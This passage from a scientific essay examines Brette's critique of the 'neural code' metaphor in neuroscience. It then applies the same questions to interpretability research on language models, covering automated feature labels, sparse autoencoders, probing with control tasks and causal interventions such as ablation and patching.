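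In 2014, Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reported an experiment that makes this idea more plausible. They stimulated the input fibres of single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets, and after a fixed interval stimulated a second input that acts as a teaching signal. With training, the cells learned to pause their firing at about the right time after the first stimulus. The researchers argued that the timing arises within the cell rather than in the network around it. The cell has therefore stored something about the interval, and pauses of this kind help to time a learned blink. But a chemical process that had become slower would produce the same pause as a molecule that stood for the number of milliseconds, so the experiment is better evidence that the cell stores information about the interval than that it stores it as a symbol.

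### Asking questions with a metaphor

Justin Garson defends the coding metaphor as a tool. He argues that it let Adrian ask how patterns of impulses relate to patterns of stimulation, and finds it hard to see how anyone could have formulated such questions without it. Brette points out that other sciences study such relations without mentioning codes. Meteorologists, for instance, ask how atmospheric pressure relates to rain.

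The comparison with weather works for Adrian's finding that a fibre fires faster under a heavier weight. It works less well for Garson's other point, that the metaphor encourages questions about purpose. One can ask how well a sense organ does its job, but nobody asks whether air pressure is well suited to indicating rain, because air pressure has no purpose. Brette agrees that questions about purpose are essential in biology. His only objections are that coding is one of several ways to ask them, and that it involves judging the animal's success by a reference outside the animal.

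Simon Laughlin's 1981 study of the fly's eye is a good example of what the metaphor can do. Suppose a cell has four distinguishable levels of response and divides the range of contrasts it meets into four equal bands. If most natural contrasts are moderate, the bands might occur with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and the response would then carry about 1.47 bits. If the cell instead used narrow bands in the middle and wide ones at the ends, so that each level occurred a quarter of the time, the same four levels would carry 2 bits. With many levels, the best response to a contrast c is

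r(c) = r_max × (the proportion of natural contrasts that are no greater than c)

Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes and recorded from cells that receive input from the fly's photoreceptors. The cells' response curve closely followed this rule. Someone who knew only that the cells respond to contrast probably couldn't have predicted the shape of that curve.

Brette himself cites Laughlin's study, and he grants that sensory transduction can be a problem of communication. To sense light, an animal has to turn electromagnetic waves into something biological, such as a flow of ions. Questions about noise and redundancy make sense here because they concern the correspondence between two kinds of physical signal. He makes a similar concession about the optic nerve, where signals from roughly a hundred million receptors have to pass through about a million fibres, nearly all of them running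 from the eye to the brain, so one can reasonably ask how the retina uses those fibres. Stevan Harnad, another commentator, also thought it harmless to speak of a neural code along sensory pathways.

But Brette thinks that other ways of looking at the retina are just as relevant, as Barlow himself noted. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres from the frog's retina that respond best to small dark objects moving across the field of view. Someone who studies coding would naturally ask how much of the scene one could reconstruct from these fibres, but it matters more to the frog whether their activity guides its tongue to a fly.

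The concession also covers only physical signals. Light and its wavelengths exist whether or not an animal is looking, but Brette doubts that categories such as "tree" exist in the world ready to be transmitted to the brain. If the mind constructs these categories, they do not exist beforehand as a message to send.

Brette accepts that the metaphor has a place in colour vision, but even there he disputes how much it explains. Gallistel claims that the brain's way of encoding colour captures much of the information that natural surfaces offer. Brette answers that species with the same surroundings have different kinds of colour vision, so the statistics of the surroundings can't be the whole explanation. For example, a dog, a person and a blackbird may share a garden, but the dog has two types of cone, most people have three and the blackbird has four. This is a sound objection to explaining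 an eye by natural scenes alone. It doesn't count against Gallistel's claim that each animal's own structure fixes its set of possible messages, which these three eyes illustrate well.

### Narrower definitions

Neuroscientists could also keep the word and define it so that it no longer misleads. Schultz and Gava propose that the neural code is simply the set of rules that neurons obey. Brette objects only that people who say a neuron encodes a stimulus mean more than that. Under this definition, "researchers have found part of the code" would mean only that they had found a regularity, and would not support claims about reading or decoding.

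Schultz and Gava also give a more specific version, in which the rules govern how sensory events map onto neuronal activity. Brette thinks the word "map" presupposes the input-output picture that Keijzer criticized, and he prefers to speak of a coupling between brain and world.

Bjorn Merker defines "code" more strictly, as a rule-governed correspondence that is arbitrary, meaning that other assignments would have worked just as well. His model is the genetic code, in which each group of three nucleotides, or triplet, specifies an amino acid or marks the end of a protein. Small adaptor molecules match triplets to amino acids, and different adaptors would match them differently. In human mitochondria, for example, the triplet UGA specifies the amino acid tryptophan, while in most organisms it marks the end of a protein.

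Adrian's muscle fibre fails Merker's test. Heavier weights stretch its ending more and make it fire faster, so the lightest weight couldn't produce the fastest firing unless the ending were rebuilt. The signals in Skyrms's game pass, since the players would do equally well if A and B changed places. A cell in visual cortex might pass too. If it came to respond most to horizontal bars instead of vertical ones, and the cells it acts on changed their connections to match, the animal would see as well as before.

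To apply the test to the visual cell, however, an experimenter has to know what the receiving cells do with its spikes. Merker's definition therefore requires the same evidence as the claim that the brain uses the activity. That makes it useful, though it would rule out most of the ways neuroscientists now use the word "code". It also weakens one of Brette's arguments. Cellular machinery translates the genetic code without any prior knowledge of amino acids, so a literal code doesn't always need a reader who understands it.

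Brette agrees with Merker that people use "code" improperly but doesn't think this is the main problem. He wants to judge the term by the reasoning neuroscientists build on it, however they define it when asked.

### Modelling the whole loop

Brette proposes instead to model the loop from sensing to action and back, and to explain behaviour by how the loop's parts affect one another. A standard example is James Watt's steam engine governor, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder made famous in 1995 as a model of cognition without computation. The engine spins an upright shaft with two hinged, weighted arms. As the shaft speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

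One could describe this as a code for speed. When the shaft turns steadily at ω radians per second, arms of length l hang at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (l ω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians per second and 57° at 6. But the rule holds only at a steady speed. If the engine suddenly loses its load, the shaft speeds up before the arms have had time to rise, and for a moment an angle of 38° goes with a speed well above 5. To explain why the engine settles down instead of surging, an engineer needs equations for how the angle and the speed change each other over time. The table of angles and speeds isn't enough.

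The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arms do represent the speed, because the valve can work properly only if their angle corresponds to it. His view is plausible under Birch and Smortchkova's conditions, since the valve exploits this correspondence, which explains the valve's success. The equations are the same whether or not one calls the angle a representation. Van Gelder's example shows that one can explain the governor without calling the angle a representation, but not that calling it one would be wrong.

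Brette himself has reservations about control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with such devices. Someone outside the governor decides how fast the engine should run, but nobody outside an animal sets its goals. An animal also doesn't hold its internal quantities at fixed values. Its blood pressure, for instance, rises when it runs, as it should. Finally, engineers usually describe a controller with one variable for the measured state and another for the desired state, which tempts researchers to look for a neuron that encodes each.

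Paul Cisek takes the same view of the premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing movements. He reads its activity as part of selecting an action rather than as a code for one. In an experiment that he and John Kalaska published in 2005, monkeys saw two coloured marks in different places, then waited for a cue showing which colour to reach for. During the wait, cells that fire most for reaches in one direction were active at the same time as cells that fire most for the other. When the cue came, activity grew in the cells for the correct direction and fell in the others.

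A defender of codes could say that the cortex encoded two possible reaches and then one. This description fits the recordings as well as a competition between actions does, but it suggests different experiments. Someone who thinks of a code will ask how precisely they can decode each direction, while someone who thinks of a competition will ask how the two groups of cells suppress each other and what makes one of them win.

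### Would another vocabulary stop the inference?

Giulia Frezza and Pierluigi Zoccolotti suggest in their commentary that the coding metaphor may have succeeded because it is imprecise. They warn that when a metaphor is dominant, its assumptions are hard to see, which discourages people from looking for counterexamples. Jones and Kording likewise think that language affects which models neuroscientists build, and that those models affect which experiments they do.

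Evidence from outside neuroscience that metaphors affect reasoning is mixed. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a beast attacking a city were more likely to recommend catching and punishing criminals than people who read about crime as a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues looked for the effect again in 2014 and didn't find it. Both studies tested members of the public who had read a short paragraph, so they are a poor guide to how a term affects specialists who have used it for decades.

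Neuroscientists also make the faulty inference without mentioning codes. People came to call the frog's fibres "bug detectors", although a small dark disc on a wire also makes them fire. The term "mirror neuron" likewise suggests a function, even in an otherwise cautious sentence.

Research on the motor cortex provides a stricter test, because there a group of researchers deliberately gave up the coding question. For decades, physiologists had tried to express the firing r of each cell as a function of features of the movement:

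r = F(direction, speed, force, …)

They couldn't agree on which features belonged in the formula, partly because direction, speed and force vary together in ordinary reaches. Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues asked instead how the activity of the whole population at one moment leads to its activity at the next:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the list of all the cells' firing rates and u is the input from elsewhere. In 2012 they reported that the population's activity follows a rotating path during a reach, even though the arm does not. They took this as a sign of how the cortex generates movements.

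This was a new and productive question, which supports Brette's belief that neuroscience can manage without codes. But in 2019 Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues argued that the same analysis will find rotations in any population whose cells reach peak activity one after another, whatever causes the sequence. If they are right, the rotations alone are weak evidence of how the cortex produces a movement. Researchers who had switched from codes to dynamics still had to ask whether a pattern in their recordings was part of the mechanism.

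Neuroscientists can also keep the word and avoid the inference. Panzeri and colleagues did so by including in their definition of a neural code the requirement that the animal use it. Giving up the word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better inferences. It might still help, because an author who can't write "encodes" has to choose between "varies with" and "is used for", and readers can then check the evidence for that claim.

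Artificial intelligence offers another test of how useful the concept is. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argue that coding is an insufficient guide to building a system that learns to pursue goals in a complex and changing environment. Their reason, which resembles Brette's point about loops, is that what an agent perceives depends on what it has just done, so a designer has no fixed set of stimuli to encode in advance. Working at DeepMind, they found that the most valuable theory came from the study of control, optimization and learning.

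Santoro and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position in a simulated enclosure. Some of its units became active at points on a regular triangular grid, much as grid cells in a rat's brain do, although nobody had specified that pattern. But the designers had chosen the network's output, which was the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks and found that most learned the task without developing grids, which appeared only with particular choices of output. The details of the code therefore mattered a good deal in explaining the grids.

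The argument from AI is also limited, because a concept can describe something correctly even if it is a poor guide to building it. Wheat has a genetic code, for example, but farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about it.

### The debate since 2020

Neuroscientists have taken up Brette's warning about inference more than his advice about the word. Pohl and colleagues cite him on the link between use and causality, but they aim to clarify "representation", not replace it. A 2025 paper in *Cell* is titled *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*. One title isn't evidence of how common the word is, but it shows that a leading journal still accepts it without comment.

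Brette has since extended his criticism to other concepts. In 2020, on Brain Inspired's *BI 079 Romain Brette*, he discussed how neuroscientists misuse the word "code". Middlebrooks (2026) reports in *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* that by April 2026 he considered coding, information, representations, computation and prediction all insufficient to explain cognition. These concepts could still be useful in places, just as his 2019 response allowed for codes in the optic nerve.

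In his new book, *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette (2026) argues among other things that a brain can't literally be a computer because nobody can program it. This answers people who call the brain a computer, but not Gallistel's claim that the bee subtracts angles. A pocket calculator that can only add and subtract isn't programmable either, but it still computes. Brette acknowledges that this is why philosophers mostly discuss whether the brain computes, and he examines that question separately.

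Prediction is on his list because of theories such as predictive coding, according to which the brain predicts its sensory signals and passes on only the errors. In 2019 he called this a very narrow notion of anticipation, and one of his 2026 papers is titled *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*. His work on posture suggests a broader notion. In 2017, he and Charlotte Le Mouel argued that the way people stand is itself anticipatory. For example, a goalkeeper waiting for a penalty crouches so that he can dive faster to either side. The crouch prepares him for several possible shots without encoding a forecast of the actual one.

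The most general argument of Brette's book, *The brain, in theory*, is that brain theory borrows its concepts from engineering, although living things are not engineered. On his web page about the book, he proposes seeing the brain as a "self-organized, developing community of living entities". The page also lists a 2026 paper in which he criticizes the idea that the genome represents the organism. That criticism is compatible with Merker's example, because the genetic code relates triplets to amino acids, not genes to whole animals.

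An engineering concept can still apply to something nobody engineered. The heart is a pump, and physiologists calculate its output much as an engineer would for a factory pump. The concept transfers because a pump works the same way whether or not anyone designed it. Shannon's theory is harder to transfer because no engineer matches the sender to the receiver in an animal. Evolution, development or learning would have to do it. Skyrms's game shows that learning can do this in a simple case, and the genetic code shows that evolution has done it at least once.

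## How features in deep networks get their labels

Engineers build deep networks, but they don't decide what most of the signals inside one correspond to. Training sets the strengths of the network's connections, sometimes billions of them, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce its errors. To find out what the parts of a trained network respond to, researchers record their activity on many different inputs, much as Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex. They can record every unit at once, repeat an input exactly and look up the strength of any connection. Even so, a unit's label, like a tuning curve, usually starts with a correlation between activity and input.

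Interpretability researchers, who study how networks produce their outputs, have followed the neuroscientists' debate. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) traces the study of single units back to Adrian and to Hubel and Wiesel, and reports growing doubt about whether a population needs selective neurons to represent things accurately. Leavitt and Morcos trained artificial networks with a penalty on class selectivity, which is how much a unit's response differs between classes of input, such as dogs and lorries. They found that the networks didn't need selective units, and that selectivity sometimes made them work less well. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they concluded that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". A unit that is easy to label may therefore matter little to how the network works.

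Other researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of coding. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), for instance, suggests that brains and artificial networks share a "universal coding strategy".

### From activations to a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then computes new vectors from those in the layer before. These numbers are the network's activations, and each position in the list is a unit. Researchers also study directions, which combine many units. For an activation vector x and a direction v, the activation along v is

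v·x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

A unit is the special case in which one of the v's is 1 and the rest are 0.

Many units respond to several unrelated things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares them to biological neurons with "mixed selectivity". A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate these features. They rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

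x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training pushes the autoencoder toward a close match while keeping nearly all the z's at zero for any given token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote vectors of 2,304 numbers from one of Google's Gemma models in terms of 73,728 directions.

Researchers use a language model to describe the 73,728 directions because there are too many to describe by hand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes the procedure used at the AI company Anthropic. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

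A method that needs less computation replaces the correlation with a sorting task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used it to test a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described the passages that most activated a neuron, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages into those where the neuron was active and those where it was silent, with ten of each. Across 100 randomly chosen neurons, it sorted 87% of the passages correctly, compared with 57% for a network without this restriction on activity. Guessing would give 50%.

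A high score shows that a feature's activity varies with the described property in the passages tested, which is correspondence in Brette's sense. It doesn't show that later layers use the activity as a sign of that property.

### One neuron with three meanings

A label also depends on which texts the researchers used, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues discovered by accident and reported in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked for patterns among those that most activated a given unit in its last layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.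 A researcher with only one of these collections could have confidently given the unit a label that did not fit the top sentences from the other two.

To see how common this was, the study used four collections totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was the top ten for a unit or direction or a random selection.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets examined | Sets in which both people saw a pattern |
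|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

The units had an average of about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The samples are small, but random directions were as easy to label as BERT's units, even though nobody had any reason to think that BERT used those directions for anything.

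Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activations. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. By analogy, suppose someone picks a compass direction at random and finds the ten people who live furthest in that direction in each of four countries. Each group of ten may well be neighbours who share a dialect or an industry, even though the direction has nothing to do with either. People's readiness to see patterns also plays a part. One annotator found almost three times as many patterns per set as another.

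Some directions did have a more general meaning that held across several collections, but a unit's top ten sentences are a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Among words common in all four collections, 1.9% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend in every collection. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show one in a single collection, and almost none would in all four.

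A tuning curve depends on both the neuron and how the experimenter made the stimuli. The same cone could seem to encode wavelength or intensity, depending on which one the experimenter varied. A unit's label similarly depends on both the unit and the researchers' choice of texts, though Bolukbasi and colleagues don't mention tuning curves.

### Labels that are too broad

A collection of texts can also hide a condition on which a feature depends. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on the name "Tom" only when it comes after "Hello". If "Tom" always comes after "Hello" in the collection, the model that writes the labels will probably describe the feature as simply responding to "Tom", and the label will get a perfect score.

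Such a label can score almost as well even when the collection contains many passages that mention Tom without "Hello". Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions Tom, and only a tenth of those contain "Hello Tom". The label "the name Tom" has perfect recall, because it covers every passage in which the feature fires. But its precision is only 10%, because the feature is silent in nine tenths of the passages the label covers. A test with ten active passages and ten randomly chosen silent ones would almost never reveal this, because all the active passages contain "Tom" and the chance that any of the silent ones does is about 1%. If every silent passage instead contained "Tom" without "Hello", the label would mark all 20 passages as active and score 50%, no better than guessing.

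*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined this weakness in 18 methods for scoring labels. It tested whether each score responds properly when a description misses inputs it should cover or covers inputs it shouldn't. Most of the commonly used scores failed at least one of these tests. The paper also criticizes mixing top examples with random ones.

Researchers have found many labels that are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* used language models to turn the labels of a subset of features into search patterns, then compared where each pattern matched with where the feature fired. In this informal check, about half the labels were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAGE* (2025), which tests labels by writing new sentences, describes a feature with the published label "English negative contractions using 'n't'"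 that fired for "can't" but not for "won't" or "don't".

Some labels are wrong altogether. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes labels, associated one feature with third-person singular verbs. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that sentences written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, which instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAGE* and *SAEExplainer* both present new ways of making labels, so their examples show how labels can fail, but not how often. *FADE* (2025) reports that a substantial number of the Neuronpedia labels it tested were inaccurate, and that more capable language models write better ones.

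*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) shows how bad labels can affect other research. It trained models to describe features and scored their descriptions against existing automatic labels. When people checked 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed 43.5% of the errors to poor original labels and only 27% to plain mistakes by the trained model. These percentages apply only to the apparent failures, not to all labels.

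Labels are also hard to check because nobody has the right answers to compare them with. *DECODE* (2026) notes that different language models often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature. A low score can mean either that the description missed something or that the feature has no coherent pattern to describe.

### Probes and control tasks

A researcher who already has a property in mind can look for it with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a network's activations. They run labelled examples through the network, train the probe on the resulting activations and test it on new examples. The probe is a decoder, and its training examples supply the table of correspondences that, according to Brette, the brain doesn't have.

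Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a probe may score well because of what the probe itself has learned. They studied probes that predict which of 45 parts of speech a word is from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they invented a control task in which every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always have tag 12. Since the tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

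| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer, on ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, on an untrained layer above ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The two probes on ELMo's first layer do equally well on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorize nearly all the random tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A probe reached 96.3% accuracy even on an untrained layer, because most words usually appear as one part of speech and the word vectors fed into the layer identify the words.

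Control tasks don't always isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probes a network with a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, and this method reached 74% accuracy on random tags. Selectivity alone would make it look like a poor probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The network itself may help with a control task, because its activations identify the words that the tags are assigned to.

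Researchers have since adapted control tasks to other questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into a run without that reasoning. Earlier states succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled versions, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

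*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity shows that a representation "genuinely encodes" the target property. This is true if "encodes" means that a simple probe can recover the property without memorizing words. If it means that the network relies on the property, the conclusion is a case of semantic drift, because a control task tests the probe and not whether later layers use the property.

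### Properties the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested directly whether a successful probe shows that a network needs a property. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. They did the same with the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject and object. These are the results for one type of network:

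| Property | Probe accuracy after ordinary training | Probe accuracy when the property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1% in the two versions, which were still almost equal.

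The method for sorting sentences by tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They trained networks to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks preserved less information about it.

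Jones and Kording's equations included a neuron that follows the stimulus perfectly without affecting behaviour. The stray "c" shows how easily an artificial network can carry information that its task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that probes should not be used to identify the information a network relies on, but added that probes can still show what information is available to whatever uses the activations next.

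### Probes built from labelled features

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a network works with, a probe built from their features should need fewer examples and cope better with new conditions. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. They built probes from the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and compared them with five standard kinds of probe trained directly on the activations of a Gemma model.

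For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and tested it on separate data. When the autoencoder probes were among the options, this procedure picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some training answers were wrong.

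They also changed the test examples in eight tasks, for instance by changing the language of the sentences. The autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", one of the eight features that best separated the training examples was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but another was labeled as responding to objects and materials from scientific experiments. A language model used the labels to rank the features by relevance, and keeping only the most relevant one improved performance on this task and one other. A third task needed all eight features. The labels were therefore good enough to expose some accidental correlations, even though the features didn't make better probes.

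### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A more basic test is to apply the labelling procedure to a network with random parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on randomized versions. A Llama model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and predicted, from the label alone, whether marked words in a passage activated the feature.

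The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer networks had also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained network fresh random numbers in place of each word's vector. Labels for that network necessarily scored close to chance, because its activations were no longer related to the text.

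A random network can support good labels because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose a vector x is a mixture of a few features from a long list, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a matrix W of random connections gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the same few features are present in the same amounts. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications. In toy examples, Heap and colleagues found that these steps also preserved the structure or made it sparser.

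The labels for the random networks may be accurate, since a feature in one of them may really be active whenever a certain word appears, but that accuracy doesn't show that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers stress that they claim only that average label scores don't reveal what more trained networks contain, not that they contain nothing more than random ones.

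*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a principle from earlier work on image networks, that if a method's output stays the same after the network is randomized, the method explains nothing about the network. In the large Pythia models, the average score stayed similar after randomization, but the features themselves differed. The principle therefore doesn't quite rule out automatic labels, but it does count against using that score alone to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

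Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. Labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and probes built from the features scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. None of these autoencoders was entirely random, so the similar scores are weaker evidence against the fully trained ones than they seem. In the version with limited movement, directions could turn by up to 37°, which leaves considerable room for learning.

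Their other experiment used artificial data, so they knew the true features. Each vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, while the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well even when most of its directions aren't the features that generated them.

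### What better tests can fix

Interpretability researchers have a reply to part of the problem of context. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to Bolukbasi and colleagues that its examples came from the Pile, a large mixture of different kinds of text, and that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of those kinds. It concedes that a neuron could still mislead researchers if its strongest responses occur in only one kind of text.

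*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is an example of thorough scoring. It uses passages from separate articles for writing labels and for testing them, and includes weak activations as well as strong ones. In some of the passages where the feature is silent, a similar feature fires, so a label that is too broad is less likely to score well. Two language models from different developers each write labels and test the other's.

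| Precaution | Mistake it can reveal | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on new passages | A pattern that a few examples shared by chance | A condition that holds throughout the collection |
| Using several kinds of text | A label that fits only one of them | A dependence on contexts missing from all of them |
| Including weak activations | A label that fits only the strongest responses | A condition that applies to weak and strong responses alike |
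| Choosing silent passages that resemble active ones | A label that is too broad | A distinction that none of the chosen passages tests |
| Giving probes a control task | A probe that succeeds by memorizing | A property that the network carries but doesn't use |

These precautions answer much of Brette's first argument, about codes that depend on the details of an experiment. Researchers can also write new sentences to test a suspected condition, as *SAGE* does, and run thousands of them through a network, which doesn't tire as a monkey would. But a person or a language model still has to think of the condition, so Brette's objection that context is not a fixed list of variables still applies to text. It applies less severely because, after a bad guess, researchers need only write another sentence.

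Testing a feature on a narrow range of inputs can also make it look less meaningful than it is. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which applies automatic labelling to neurons in monkey visual cortex, notes that experimenters have traditionally tested such neurons with hundreds to thousands of images. These may not include the images a neuron responds to best. Some neurons that seemed to have no clear preference turned out to have one when experimenters showed more varied images.

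## Does the network use the feature?

A label describes when a feature is active, but later layers may not respond to that activity at all. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units that both copy it. The output y reads only unit 2:

h₁ = x

h₂ = x

y = 0 · h₁ + 1 · h₂

A probe can recover x perfectly from either unit, and the same labels fit both. But setting unit 1 to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting unit 2 to zero makes the output zero whatever the input. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several disciplines, argues that information arranged for a hypothetical decoder may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. By this argument, unit 1 may not represent x, because the rest of the network does not receive its value.

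We can tell from this network's weights whether it uses the feature. In a language model, many later layers mix a feature's activity with thousands of other numbers, so researchers usually have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes activity, usually by setting a unit to zero or by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along a direction. Steering adds some amount of a direction while the network runs. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. In each case the researcher compares the network's output with its output when left alone. In the two-unit network, which normally outputs 1 when x is 1, the results are:

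| Intervention | Output if applied to unit 1 | Output if applied to unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation: set the unit to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steering: add 4 to the unit | 1 | 5 |
| Patching: copy the unit's value from a run with x = 5 | 1 | 5 |

These results are harder to interpret in larger networks. Suppose the output were instead the larger of the two units' activities. For positive inputs, ablating either unit alone would change nothing, but ablating both would reduce the output to zero. So the network may still use a unit even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. Steering shows how later layers respond to activity that a researcher adds, but the network may never produce that activity on its own.

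Patching has the advantage of using values the network produces on real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

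### Deleting selective units

Units that respond to one class of image are the easiest to label, so it is tempting to assume that they matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image networks. They measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that excites it most and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero and measured how much worse the network's predictions became.

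In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective units tended to do less harm. Morcos and colleagues got similar results using mutual information instead of selectivity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) drew the implication for neuroscientists that a network's critical units were as likely to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning.

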